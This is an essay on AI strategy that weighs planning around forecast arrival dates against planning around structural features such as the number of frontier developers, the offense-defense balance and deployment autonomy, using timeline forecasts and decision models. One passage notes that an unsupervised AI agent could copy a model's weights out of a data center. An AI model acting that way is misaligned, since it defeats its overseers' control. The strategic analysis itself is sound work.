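# Planning AI Strategy by Structural Configuration Instead of Arrival Date

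## What is the difference between planning by date and planning by configuration?

AI strategy means deciding what governments, companies and researchers should do about AI systems far more capable than present ones. Planning by date starts from a forecast of when those systems will arrive, so someone who expects them in 2028 will fund different work from someone who expects them in 2050. Planning by configuration starts from the structure of the situation: how many companies or states can build the most capable AI, whether attackers or defenders have the easier job, and how much AI systems are allowed to do without a human's approval. "Planning by configuration" is a descriptive label, not the name of a school of thought, and writers on AI strategy often mix the two approaches without saying so.

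Suppose a government has to decide whether to pay for securing AI data centers against theft. The main prize in such a building is a model's weights, the numbers that training produces: anyone who copies the file can run the model without paying to train it. The training recipe is worth stealing too. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect that if companies train an AI that outdoes human AI researchers any time soon, China will probably be able to steal the recipe and maybe the weights as well. (They write for the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario.)

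A planner who goes by the date asks when those buildings will hold something that dangerous. The planner also needs to know the lead time of the hardening work, which is how long a measure takes to start working. If the lead time is three years and the dangerous model is one year away, the money would do more good elsewhere. If the model is twenty-five years away, the government can wait, because today's chips and locks will be obsolete by then.

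Someone planning by configuration asks how many groups already have an equally good model, because a thief gains little if a dozen do but becomes the third if only two do. They also ask whether a dollar of security costs the thief more than a dollar to get around, and what the AI agents inside the building may do unsupervised. An agent that can copy files and open network connections without anyone's approval can send the model's weights out of the building, and physical barriers don't prevent that.

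The warning from Lifland and colleagues involves both date and configuration. "Any time soon" is about the date, while China's ability to steal depends on the balance between attackers and defenders, which is part of the configuration. Theft matters because it would add another leading competitor.

### Timelines, and where the forecasts stood in late 2026

A timeline is a probability distribution over the date when AI reaches a stated level of capability or effect. The level matters as much as the date. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work, but forecasters use different thresholds. Transformative AI means AI that changes civilization, for example by doubling the pace of technological progress.

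In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord gives 2038 as his median date for transformative AI. His 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years away, with a 10% chance that transformative AI arrives sooner and a 10% chance that it arrives later. Ord compares this with the timeline of Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027* and is well known for expecting early dates. Kokotajlo was forecasting AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. His median was 2030, with an 80% interval from 2027 to some point after 2050.

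Kokotajlo, who has a reputation for short timelines, gave a one-in-ten chance that the wait would last more than about 25 years. His distribution puts 28% on the current US presidential term, 35% on the next, 13% on the one after and 24% on everything later. Anyone who plans for 2030 alone ignores most of that distribution. A fair version of planning by date has to use all of it, and may also weight each year by leverage, the expected effect of a given effort if that timeline turns out to be correct.

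Kokotajlo's forecasts have since changed. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that his median for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. (An automated coder is AI good enough that an AGI company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work.) In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) moved the dates slightly earlier. Kokotajlo then gave even odds that a superhuman AI researcher, meaning AI researchers that a company would rather keep than its human ones, would exist before 2029. By November 10, all six forecasters in the Q3.5 update expected one in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed progress. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028. Kokotajlo's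 earlier forecast in Ord's essay gave a 27% chance of AI meeting almost the same standard by 2028.

Most of this came from one METR study of how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. METR, an organization that measures what AI models can do, estimated that progress there was roughly twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the comparison period as March 2024 to October 2025. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI itself accounted for a 1.7-fold speed-up. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4%. Their extrapolations then put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between February 2027 and mid-2028.

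The evidence is hard for outsiders to check. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, and much of the redacted material could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. A government that sets its security budget by the November forecast is relying indirectly on documents it has probably not seen.

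Other forecasters expect AGI much later than 2027. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean comparison of predictions, reports a median of 2050 from LEAP, a panel of experts and practiced forecasters run by the Forecasting Research Institute. LEAP defines AGI as AI that beats top-decile experts at 90% of non-physical tasks for no more than five times the human cost. Lee contrasts this with the investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026*, which predicts "AGI 2027" without defining AGI. The LEAP forecast should be discounted somewhat because the panel answered in April and May, before the METR assessment, and because similar forecasters have recently underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against the previous 18 months and found that superforecasters, people with excellent records on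 geopolitical questions, had underestimated progress the most, while AI experts had underestimated it by less. However, that record covers only 18 months, so it can't settle a disagreement about 2050.

### Time horizons

Many of these forecasts use METR's time horizon. METR gives an AI agent a large set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and estimates how long each would take a human expert, usually by paying experts to try. It then fits a curve of the agent's success rate against the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The agent's chance of success can still vary widely between tasks of that length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed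 at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR (2026) calculated that the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The horizon of public models had risen from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. At the newer rate, the horizon grows about tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the older rate.

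The growth rate in METR's time horizon trend looks reliable. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty about human completion times through the whole calculation, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. The horizons themselves were less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That hardly matters for a date forecast, since such a shift equals only about four months of growth at the current pace.

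The bigger doubt is whether tidy test tasks resemble real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's data with what OpenAI and Google report from inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. If the gap is constant, it amounts to about five doublings, or a year and a half of delay, but Naam thinks it is widening. Lifland and colleagues also concede that nobody knows which horizon would count as the arrival of an automated coder, or whether any finite one would.

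Some dates in this debate are goals rather than forecasts. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives March 2028 as the company's goal for an automated AI researcher. OpenAI's earlier goal was an "automated research intern" by September 2026, meaning a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By its own measurements, OpenAI met that goal on time. Todd's scoring suggests a rough correction for the 2028 goal. AI company leaders were a little too optimistic, and what they expected in six months tended to take six to 18. If the same ratio applies to longer-range goals, which is a guess, OpenAI's automated researcher would arrive between March 2028 and early 2031. A regulator could reasonably plan around the goal anyway, because a company with a deadline will hire, build and lobby to meet it.

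### Structural variables

It is hard to base a construction budget on a forecast that moves by a year or more between August and November. This is much of the appeal of structural variables, which are features of the strategic situation that a planner can describe without naming a year. They can change too, but a planner can observe them. Three of them matter most.

The **number of frontier actors** is the number of companies or states able to build AI at or near the most capable level. The count depends on the unit: a regulator worried about racing would count three American companies as three actors, while a diplomat who counts countries would count them as one. It also depends on what "near" means. One workable rule is to choose a lag, say six months, and count every developer whose best model today matches what the leader had six months ago on the same tests. Public test scores will miss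 models that companies keep for internal use, so a careful count needs disclosure or inspection. The Anthropic redactions give an idea of how much an inspector can pass on.

**Offense-defense balance** is how costly it is to attack successfully compared with defending successfully in a given domain. A government could measure it fairly directly for data centers by hiring a red team, a group paid to attack a system so that its owner learns the weak points, and raising the team's budget until it gets a decoy weights file out of the building. The government would then find out what the owner must spend to stop a team with that budget. If it takes ten million dollars of defense to stop a million-dollar attack, attack has the advantage. The result applies only to the domain tested. A measurement for network intrusion is of little use for judging the threat from bribed employees, and of no use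 for engineered viruses.

**Deployment autonomy** is how much an AI system is permitted to do without human approval, which is separate from what it is able to do. An observer would check the permission settings and logs to see which kinds of action go through without human sign-off. OpenAI says that people there still set research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy systems, but this leaves open how many smaller decisions its coding agents make.

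According to METR, a time horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long an agent can or may act alone. A company can require approval for every command from a model with a 27-hour horizon while giving a much weaker model the password to the payroll system.

A few other variables will come up often enough to need a definition:

- Takeoff speed is how fast AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it. A planner counts it in months or years elapsed, so it needs no calendar date.
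- Alignment difficulty is how hard it is to make a highly capable AI reliably pursue what its developers intend.
- Ease of catching up is how quickly and cheaply a follower can match the leader. Where that is hard and takeoff is fast, the leader may gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all others.

A configuration is a combination of values of these variables, such as few actors, attack favored, and high autonomy. Even with two values for each of the three main variables, there are eight configurations.

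### The two plans stated formally

Let t be the year the AI in question arrives, s the configuration, and a an action. A date plan is a rule a(t) that assigns an action to each arrival year, and a configuration plan is a rule a(s) that assigns an action to each configuration. Nobody knows t, and s is often uncertain too, so in practice each planner picks the action with the best average value. The date planner averages over possible arrival years, and the configuration planner averages over possible configurations.

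How well an action turns out can depend on both. Write its value as V(a, s, t). The test of independence is then:

Within configuration s, the recommended action a\* does not depend on the arrival date if V(a\*, s, t) ≥ V(a, s, t) for every available action a and every date t.

One test holds the configuration fixed and checks whether the same action stays best across all arrival dates. The other holds the date fixed and checks whether the same action stays best across configurations.

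The data-center decision illustrates this with invented numbers. Hardening starts in January 2027, takes a year and costs 3 units, while doing nothing has a value of zero. Preventing theft of the newly arrived AI's weights is worth 10 units if there are two frontier actors and 1 unit if there are twelve.

| Arrival of the AI | Value of hardening now, two actors | Value of hardening now, twelve actors |
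|---|---|---|
| Mid-2027 | −3 | −3 |
| 2030 | +7 | −2 |
| 2040 | +7 | −2 |

With twelve actors, "don't pay" is best for every date. With two actors, "pay" is best for 2030 and 2040 but not for mid-2027, when construction would still be under way. The date matters here only because of the lead time, so the recommendation is the same for any arrival more than a year away. Mid-2027 is no longer a corner case under the November forecasts. The result for 2030 changes from +7 with two actors to −2 with twelve, so whether to pay depends on the configuration.

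The result also depends on which actions are available. Suppose a third option is to wait until 2035 and harden then, at a cost of 2 units because the equipment will be better. If the AI arrives in 2040 and there are two actors, waiting scores 8 and beats paying now, so "pay now" fails the test again, this time for a late arrival date. Nearly every recommendation will fail for some date once "do it later" is an option, so a strict pass or fail is too coarse to be much use alone.

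Regret is a less strict measure of how much worse an action does in a given future than the best action available there. For the 2040 arrival, paying for the hardening now has a regret of 1. For the 2030 arrival, waiting until 2035 has a regret of 7, because the hardening isn't done in time. A recommendation is stable if it remains best, or has low regret, across the futures compared. With two actors and at least a year's warning, paying now isn't always best, but it is stable, unlike waiting.

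The test deliberately leaves out the possibility that the configuration may shift with the date. Forethought's essay gives the example of an arrival in 2035, by which time different companies may lead and China may have pulled ahead on chips. Passing the test means only that the date adds nothing once the configuration is known. Even if a recommendation passes in every configuration, a planner may still want a date forecast to help guess which configuration will hold.

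### Capability thresholds

An intermediate kind of plan ties an action to a measured level of AI ability. For example, a government might decide to have its data centers secure before any model can complete month-long tasks half the time. In planning terms, the time horizon (the length of task a model can complete half the time) would be the signpost, an observable sign that conditions are changing. The trigger would be the time horizon at which the prepared work starts.

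Such a plan resembles a date plan because capability tends to rise over time. If the 3.6-month doubling held exactly, models would get from 27 hours to a working month, about 167 hours, in nine or ten months, and "when horizons reach a month" would mean the same as "in September 2027." The plan also resembles a configuration plan because the planner reads the value off a test. If growth fell back to the old seven-month pace, models would reach the same threshold around the middle of 2028, and the plan wouldn't need rewriting. But a threshold on capability alone doesn't take into account who has the capability. In the example above, whether the security is worth buying depends on whether two developers have reached the month-long horizon or twelve.

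Planning by configuration also requires forecasts because preparation takes time. If the hardening takes a year, it has to start a year before models reach the dangerous level, so the trigger has to be set below that level. How far below depends on the growth rate. The trigger would be about a tenth of the dangerous horizon at the current pace, and a little under a third of it at the old pace.

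## What does planning by date get right?

For slow efforts, a planner needs some idea of when AI will transform the world. A government can wait for a warning sign before securing a data center, which may take a year, and still finish in time. Starting a new field of research takes closer to ten years, so anyone who waits for the sign will start too late. The date also matters because some work loses its value after the transformation, and because the same effort may achieve more in one period than in another.

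### Slow payoffs

In the Forethought essay on broad timelines, Toby Ord lists efforts that can be very valuable but take years to pay off, such as founding a research field, an organization or a movement, writing a book, doing foundational research, finishing a PhD, changing careers, rising through a large institution, or training students in AI safety and governance. Quicker options beat most of these over three years, but the slow ones can win by a lot over ten or twenty, because some of them compound. For example, each person who joins a movement can recruit others. Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill launched Giving What We Can in 2009 to encourage people to give more of their income to charity, and more than 10,000 people have joined. About ten years ago, the researcher Allan Dafoe was still trying to found the field of AI governance, which now has hundreds of practitioners. Ord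 picked these examples in hindsight and they are all successes, so they are better evidence of how big the payoff can be than of how likely it is.

Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have a real effect. That includes the time to plan it, find a publisher, write it and publish it, plus another year or more for readers to act on it. Ord gives transformative AI about a one-in-five chance of arriving within those five years. If the book would be worthless in that case, its expected value is about 80% of what it would otherwise have been.

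The same calculation works for any effort that pays off all at once after L years. If V is its value when it comes in time, and T is the number of years until transformative AI, then

expected value = V × P(T > L).

On Ord's numbers, the book is worth writing only if it is 1.25 times as valuable as the best quick project. On Kokotajlo's older forecast, which had a median of 2030, the book would more likely than not come too late, so it would have to be more than twice as valuable. For someone who puts 90% on arrival within five years, it would have to be ten times as valuable. Ord points out that people's best option is often several times as good as their second best, and guesses that a best option taking five to ten years would still be the best about half the time after allowing for AI timelines. That seems reasonable with a median of 2038, but with the November 2026 forecasts, far fewer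 slow projects would still be the best option.

Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, accepts those forecasts and expects superintelligence around early 2028 unless someone slows progress. Jurkovic thinks that in many scenarios where the leading company fails to solve alignment, only a pause or an aggressive slowdown in the next 6–12 months would prevent a catastrophe. Most nontechnical people in AI safety are working on plans that won't produce results that soon. Jurkovic wants them to lobby California's government or press AI companies to slow down voluntarily, and to lobby in Washington if a much worse AI incident occurs.

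This follows from the forecast, but it would be a bad rule if everyone adopted it. If the whole field dropped its slow projects and AI then arrived in 2035, the field would have missed the chance to finish them. Ord advises that the field's portfolio as a whole should lean toward early arrival by more than the probabilities alone would justify, while some people keep working on projects that take five years or more.

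### Work that AI overtakes

An effort can also finish on time and lose its value afterwards. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a scientist at Anthropic, warned young researchers at a Stanford conference in June 2026 that a single prompt to an AI model may soon outdo a result that took two years to produce, according to Huxiu's *Anthropic科学家：若AGI三年内到来，传统学术职业规划面临重构* (2026). Sohl-Dickstein advised them to choose research that gains from growing computing power.

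In *On the Value of Doing a PhD in the Age of AI*, Isola (2026) still thinks a five-year PhD is worth starting, partly because students can change direction as the field moves. Isola also considers a student working on cancer diagnosis who hears that AI will cure cancer in N years. The student's work can save lives during those years, and N might turn out to be ten times as large as predicted.

Both of them can be right, because they have different kinds of benefit in mind. A diagnostic tool helps patients every year that hospitals use it, so it still does good in 2028 even if it becomes obsolete in 2030. But a theoretical result that nobody needs until 2032 may never help anyone. Planning by date requires asking how much of the benefit comes before AI overtakes the work.

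### Whether to take a master's degree

*Timelines to what?* (Levin, 2026) works through a case where the benefit comes year by year. Someone is choosing between an entry-level policy job now and a master's in public policy from January 2027 to December 2028. The degree would make them 40% more effective in each year until the end of 2036 and would make no difference after that.

Suppose first that transformative AI arrives at the end of 2033 and careers stop mattering then. The job gives seven years of work. The degree leaves five years at 1.4 times the impact, which is also worth seven, so the two options tie. With T years until arrival, the degree is better if 1.4 × (T − 2) > T, which means T > 7. A planner who uses only a median date would therefore change the advice completely if the median moved from late 2033 to early 2034. Levin then spreads arrival over a range of dates, and the degree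 is only slightly better.

Levin next drops the idea that AI's arrival is a deadline. Important decisions about AI will come before, during and after its arrival, so Levin asks what share of their total importance falls in each period. The shares come from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who roughly endorsed them in conversation. Levin then multiplies each share by a leverage weight for that period.

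| Period | Share of decision importance | Leverage weight | Product | Share after rescaling to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 45 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 25 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 20 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13.3 | 13% |

Planners have two reasons to give the early years more weight. If AI comes soon, fewer people will have had time to work on the problem, so each person's work matters more. That work is also easier to target, because the companies, technical methods and political leaders involved will probably be the ones already in place.

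This comparison assumes that a student who takes the degree has no impact before 2029. It leaves out the years after 2036, because the degree makes no difference then. The years 2029–2036 are worth 25 + 20 = 45 points. Without leverage weights, the job scores 15 + 45 = 60 and the degree scores slightly higher, at 1.4 × 45 = 63. With Levin's weight of 3 on the years before 2029, the job scores 3 × 15 + 45 = 90 and the degree still scores 63.

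Write w for the weight on the early years. The degree wins only if its gain is larger than its cost:

0.4 × 45 > 15 × w, which means w < 1.2.

So the advice changes from the degree to the job once an hour of work before 2029 is worth only 1.2 times as much as an hour in the following eight years. Levin got the weight of 3 by adapting the median answers to a slightly different question in a 2024 internal survey, and admits that it may be totally wrong. Even at half that weight, the job would still be the better choice. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) questions whether early timelines deserve extra weight at all, and the degree is the better choice for anyone who puts the weight below 1.2.

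Some students should go even if the weight is 3. The degree breaks even at that weight if it doubles their impact, which is plausible for someone who can't get the job they want without it. It also breaks even if it raises their impact by 40% and they can keep up 60% of their policy work while studying.

The 15% share of importance given to the years before 2029 is more fragile than the leverage weight. If that share were 18% and the other shares shrank in proportion, the degree would be the worse choice even without any leverage weight. Levin worked from a 25% chance that AI fully automates AI research and development by September 2028. The November forecasts from Lifland and colleagues are much earlier and would very likely add at least three points to the pre-2029 share.

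### Which work should come first

The master's degree is an example of a wider choice between doing useful work now and building the capacity to do more later. *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (Ord, 2014) explains how that choice depends on the date.

Ord's reason for waiting is nearsightedness, meaning that the further off a danger is, the harder it is to see what would help. A researcher who spends ten years on one approach to AI safety may find that AI companies use another design, or that somebody else would have done the work anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

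Other work gains from an early start. If a movement is heading in the wrong direction, correcting it early prevents more wasted effort. Skills and political influence are useful for longer if people acquire them sooner. Money and movements can grow, and Ord thought that an hour spent recruiting could lead to a hundred hours of later work. Some research has serial depth, meaning each step must wait for the one before. Ord was least sure about this effect, because it wasn't clear how many years ahead such research needs to start.

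In a survey of 174 experts, the median estimate for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, and leading AI researchers said 2050. Planning for a wait of 25 to 35 years, Ord recommended that people first work on direction and growth, then build up flexible resources such as money and influence, and leave most specialist technical work until later. Ord still considered early technical research worthwhile if it would show whether the danger was real or bring academics into the field.

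The same reasoning leads to nearly opposite advice when AI is two years away. A movement that grows by 20% a year without hitting a ceiling becomes about 95 times as large in 25 years, but only 1.44 times as large in two. Nearsightedness is also a much smaller problem, because researchers can already study the models and companies in question. The best argument for planning by date is probably that the date determines which of Ord's considerations matter most.

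Uncertainty about the date also favors some direct work early. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) compares safety work aimed at AI arriving within 20 years with work aimed at AI arriving in 20 to 70 years. When nobody knows how hard a problem is, the chance of solving it rises roughly with the logarithm of the total work done, so an extra hour is worth about 1/x once the field has put in x hours. If AI comes early, the field will have put in fewer hours, so each extra hour is worth more.

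Cotton-Barratt collected estimates from a handful of colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and used the medians. By these estimates, early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as late arrival, work aimed at it was 1.5 times as well targeted, and the late-arrival problem would receive ten times as much total work. Multiplying these gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so an extra hour on the early problem was worth about three times as much as one on the late problem. In a second model, work today attracts more work in future, so the comparison depends on how much work each problem has already received. The late-arrival problem had received three times as much, which gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66 and makes the late problem about one and a half times as valuable to work on.

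The two models are built to err in opposite directions, and the estimates varied so much that using a different colleague's numbers could reverse the answer. Ord nevertheless added a paragraph to the 2014 essay accepting the argument as a major reason for early direct work. The case has since become stronger. With the other estimates unchanged, even the second model favors the early problem if early arrival is more than a third as likely as late arrival. In 2015, "early" meant by 2035, and Ord's current median of 2038 implies odds well above that threshold.

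### When to spend the money

Funders face the same choice between acting now and building capacity. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, modeled a single funder who controls all the money for reducing AI risk. Each year the funder spends some of it on research, which adds to what is known about making AGI safe, and some on influence over the companies building AGI. The rest earns a return. Research and influence together determine how prepared the world is, and the chance that AGI goes well follows an S-shaped curve: it rises slowly at first, then steeply, then levels off. The funder picks the spending schedule that maximizes

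U = ∫ p(t) × Q(t) × e^(−dt) dt,

where p(t) is the probability density for AGI arriving at time t, Q(t) is the chance that it goes well if it arrives then, and d is a discount rate for other catastrophes that would make the work pointless.

The funder started with $4 billion, which grew at 20% a year at first and 8.5% eventually. The discount rate was 2%. Doubling yearly spending produced only 1.23 times as much progress for research and 1.15 times as much for influence. Influence faded with a half-life of about 2.8 years and became more expensive as other groups competed for it. The difficulty cases differed in both the steepness of the curve and the chance that AGI would go well if it arrived immediately, which was 25% in the easy case, 10% in the medium case and 4% in the hard case. The table gives the approximate best yearly spending up to 2030, as a share of the funder's capital.

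| Difficulty | AGI median 2030 | AGI median 2040 | AGI median 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5–6.5% |

An earlier median date means faster spending in every row. A harder problem calls for more spending if AGI is near and less if it is far away. The S-shaped curve probably explains this, since a funder far from the steep part can do better by saving until they can afford to reach it. The best spending rate therefore depends on difficulty as well as the date, but for a hard problem the date changes it by a factor of five or more.

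Cook and Corlouer put actual spending at no more than 3% a year, below every number in the table. When they drew nearly all the inputs at random from wide ranges instead of fixing them, the best constant rate was 4–6%, or about 8% until 2030 and 6% afterwards if the rate could change once. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* describes an earlier spending model in which the best rate stayed at or below 5% even with an aggressive AGI timeline. So the advice to spend more than 3% looks fairly solid, but the 35% figure depends a lot on the details.

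Those details are rough. The model has around 40 adjustable inputs, and Cook says some got no more than five minutes' thought. It largely leaves out safety research that other people pay for, which Cook and Corlouer consider its biggest weakness. It also assumes the funder can't affect the arrival date, so it can't be used to estimate the value of a campaign to slow AI down.

Funding has been less predictable than the model assumed. More than half of the money Cook counted as available to the effective altruism movement belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose crypto exchange FTX collapsed within weeks of publication. In September 2026, Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported that the next $40 billion a year depended on two stock-market listings. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, notes that Anthropic has since gone public, and suspects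 that many of the field's funders have fortunes tied to AI companies. If Chen is right, the field will have plenty of money if AI advances quickly but much less if it stalls. A funder who holds AI shares to save for a late arrival may therefore lose those savings in the case they were meant for.

Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, compared a forecast with a median of 2027 to one with a median of 2039. In the model, a funder who was nearly certain of the wrong forecast could improve the chance of success by roughly 20–40% by switching to the right one and adjusting their spending. But shifting their confidence by less than ten percentage points made almost no difference, and even going from 40% to 60% made little. A funder can therefore ignore most forecast updates, though a change as big as the one in November 2026 is worth acting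 on.

AI companies have a similar decision to make about computing power. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that divides its chips among making AI more capable, making it safer, and serving customers during the takeoff, the period of rapid advance. Under Gan's baseline assumptions, safety work paid for by customers should come early in the takeoff, because the resulting knowledge lowers the risk from then on. In the model, doing this work early cuts a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed to 51%, and a 25% chance to 14%. The takeoff could start in 2027 or 2040. A company can follow this advice without predicting the year, but it needs to know how far along the takeoff is.

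### A national strategy keyed to the date

Governments can organize a strategy around the expected date. In *Sprinters, Marathoners & Skeptics on the Future of AI & Power*, Webster (2025) sorts American national security thinkers into three camps. Sprinters think AGI, which Webster defines as human-level intelligence, is imminent. Marathoners expect AI to spread through the economy one sector at a time, with no AGI by 2030 and maybe none ever. Skeptics think AGI is decades away, if it comes at all, and compare the excitement to the dot-com bubble.

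Webster thinks that if the sprinters are right, the United States should do all it can to reach AGI before China. It would build huge data centers for training models, power them by any available means, hoard advanced chips and keep them from China, and guard key sites such as the Spruce Pine facility in North Carolina, which produces ultra-pure quartz for the chip industry. The money would come from other long-term defense programs, possibly including a new fighter jet and attack submarine.

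Someone who expects a marathon would put adoption first. The country would need many smaller data centers near the people using AI, along with solar power, batteries, a bigger grid and eventually advanced nuclear reactors. It would also need more skilled workers, with India as an important partner. This plan differs from the one for a sprint partly because of lead times. Webster doesn't expect many advanced reactors before the 2030s, which would be too late to help in a sprint. If the skeptics are right, the main danger is overbuilding, and the money should go to ships and long-range weapons.

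Webster recommended the marathon for now, because AGI looked unlikely in the near term and a marathoner can speed up or slow down as events require. Sprinters can limit their losses by sharing costs with allies, but looser chip controls abroad might let Chinese companies get the chips. Skeptics can do little to hedge except watch what happens. Webster's advice for all three camps included continuing to admit skilled foreign workers, avoiding tariffs on AI goods from trusted partners, and expanding the energy supply.

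That was in August 2025. Fifteen months later, the forecast had changed enough that a sprint might be the right choice under Webster's own rule of adjusting to events. The marathon's flexibility is worth less than it seems if AGI is a year away, because a government that starts looking for power plant sites now won't have the electricity by then.

The sprinters' strategy also assumes that the first country to reach AGI will keep its advantage more or less permanently. If AGI arrives in 2028 and the other side catches up six months later, giving up a submarine program to be first would be a poor trade. Webster's camps combine a belief about when AGI will arrive with a belief about how it will change the balance of power, and the case for sprinting needs both.

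### Which milestone does the date refer to?

A common objection to planning by date is that people disagree about what is supposed to arrive. Lifland and colleagues alone have separate forecasts for the automated coder, the superhuman AI researcher and AI that beats top experts at virtually everything. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecasts full automation of AI research and development, raising the chance of it by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. Someone who plans to finish "before AGI" could mean any of these milestones, and they may be years apart.

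Ord replies that a vague milestone can still be useful from far away. Hikers climbing toward a cloud can't say exactly when they enter it, but they are right to pack ropes for the part where they can't see. However, the milestone becomes less useful as it gets closer, and Ord concedes that people can already argue over whether current AI counts as AGI.

Levin suggests a better approach for planners, which is to estimate when people will make the most important decisions about the technology instead of when it will arrive. The two dates can be quite different. Levin uses Greenblatt's capability forecast, which gives a 50% chance of fully automated AI research and development by March 2031. Greenblatt also estimates that 40% of the total importance of decisions falls before 2033 and another 20% from 2033 through 2036. If that 20% is spread evenly over the four years, the halfway point is the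 end of 2034, nearly four years after the median date for automation. A civil servant who will be senior enough to influence decisions in 2033 may therefore have a worthwhile career ahead even if AI is doing all the AI research by 2031.

The drawback is that nobody can check a forecast of when the important decisions will be made. In 2028, people will be able to see whether a company still employs human AI researchers, but they won't be able to measure whether 15% of the important decisions have been made. The share made by any given date also depends on who gets to decide. If a single company has a large lead in 2028, its choices that year may matter more than everything that follows, but if a dozen companies and several governments are evenly matched, the decisions could stretch over decades.

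## Why plan by configuration, and which configurations have been proposed?

Anyone who forecasts when the important decisions will fall is already guessing who will make them. Planning by configuration puts that guess first. The argument for it has four premises:

1. Experts disagree widely about when advanced AI will arrive.
2. They won't settle the disagreement before governments and companies have to act.
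3. A plan that relies on one forecast fails if the forecast is wrong.
4. Many choices depend on features of the situation other than the date.

Planners should therefore organize their choices around those other features.

Forecasts of when artificial general intelligence will arrive differ by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reviews the forecasts for RAND, an American policy research organization. (AI models drafted most of the text, and the researchers checked and revised it.) In the latest large survey it cites, from 2023, AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labor. Rewording a question can move the answers by another 10 to 15 years. Definitions explain only part of the disagreement, because people with similar training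 who work in the same organization and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions. Forecasts have generally moved earlier since that survey, but in 2026 the AI Futures Project's forecasters and the LEAP panel still differ by more than 20 years.

Whether experts will agree on an arrival date in time depends on which forecast is right. If superhuman AI researchers arrive in 2027, everyone will know soon, but too late to start anything with a long lead time. If they arrive in 2045, planners will learn a good deal before then, because each year will rule out more of the early forecasts. Sarma and colleagues write only that the uncertainty may not resolve before the big decisions, and the evidence doesn't support a stronger claim.

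A wrong forecast can do a lot of harm, as it would to Webster's sprinters if AGI took until 2045. That is a reason to prepare for several futures, but not to prefer configurations to dates. A date planner who uses the whole distribution, as Ord does, already prepares for several futures, and a government that plans for only one configuration is just as exposed as one that plans for only one year.

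The case for planning by configuration rests mainly on the claim that many choices depend on something other than the date. In the data-center example, whether hardening was worthwhile depended on the number of frontier actors, and moving the arrival from 2030 to 2040 changed nothing. Sarma and colleagues compare AGI to a crisis over Taiwan, which American planners prepare for without first agreeing on its probability. Those planners need to know which allies would join and what would happen to the chip factories, and the year matters mostly because it affects those things. The only way to find out how many AI policy choices are like this is to check them one at a time.

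### Robust Decision Making

RAND's Robust Decision Making is a method for planning without a best forecast. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) used sustainable development as their example. They asked which actions today would serve our long-term interests, rather than what the long-term future will bring.

Ordinary decision analysis uses a model to describe the most likely future and then picks the best plan for it. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, argue that this isn't enough when the future is hard to predict. In Robust Decision Making, the analyst uses the model to find out where a plan breaks:

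1. The analyst lists the uncertain features of the situation, the available actions and a measure of success, and builds a model that connects them.
2. A computer runs a candidate plan through thousands of combinations of the uncertain features.
3. The analyst searches the failures for conditions they have in common. An algorithm can help by looking for a region, such as "fewer than four actors and attack favored," that contains many failures and few successes.
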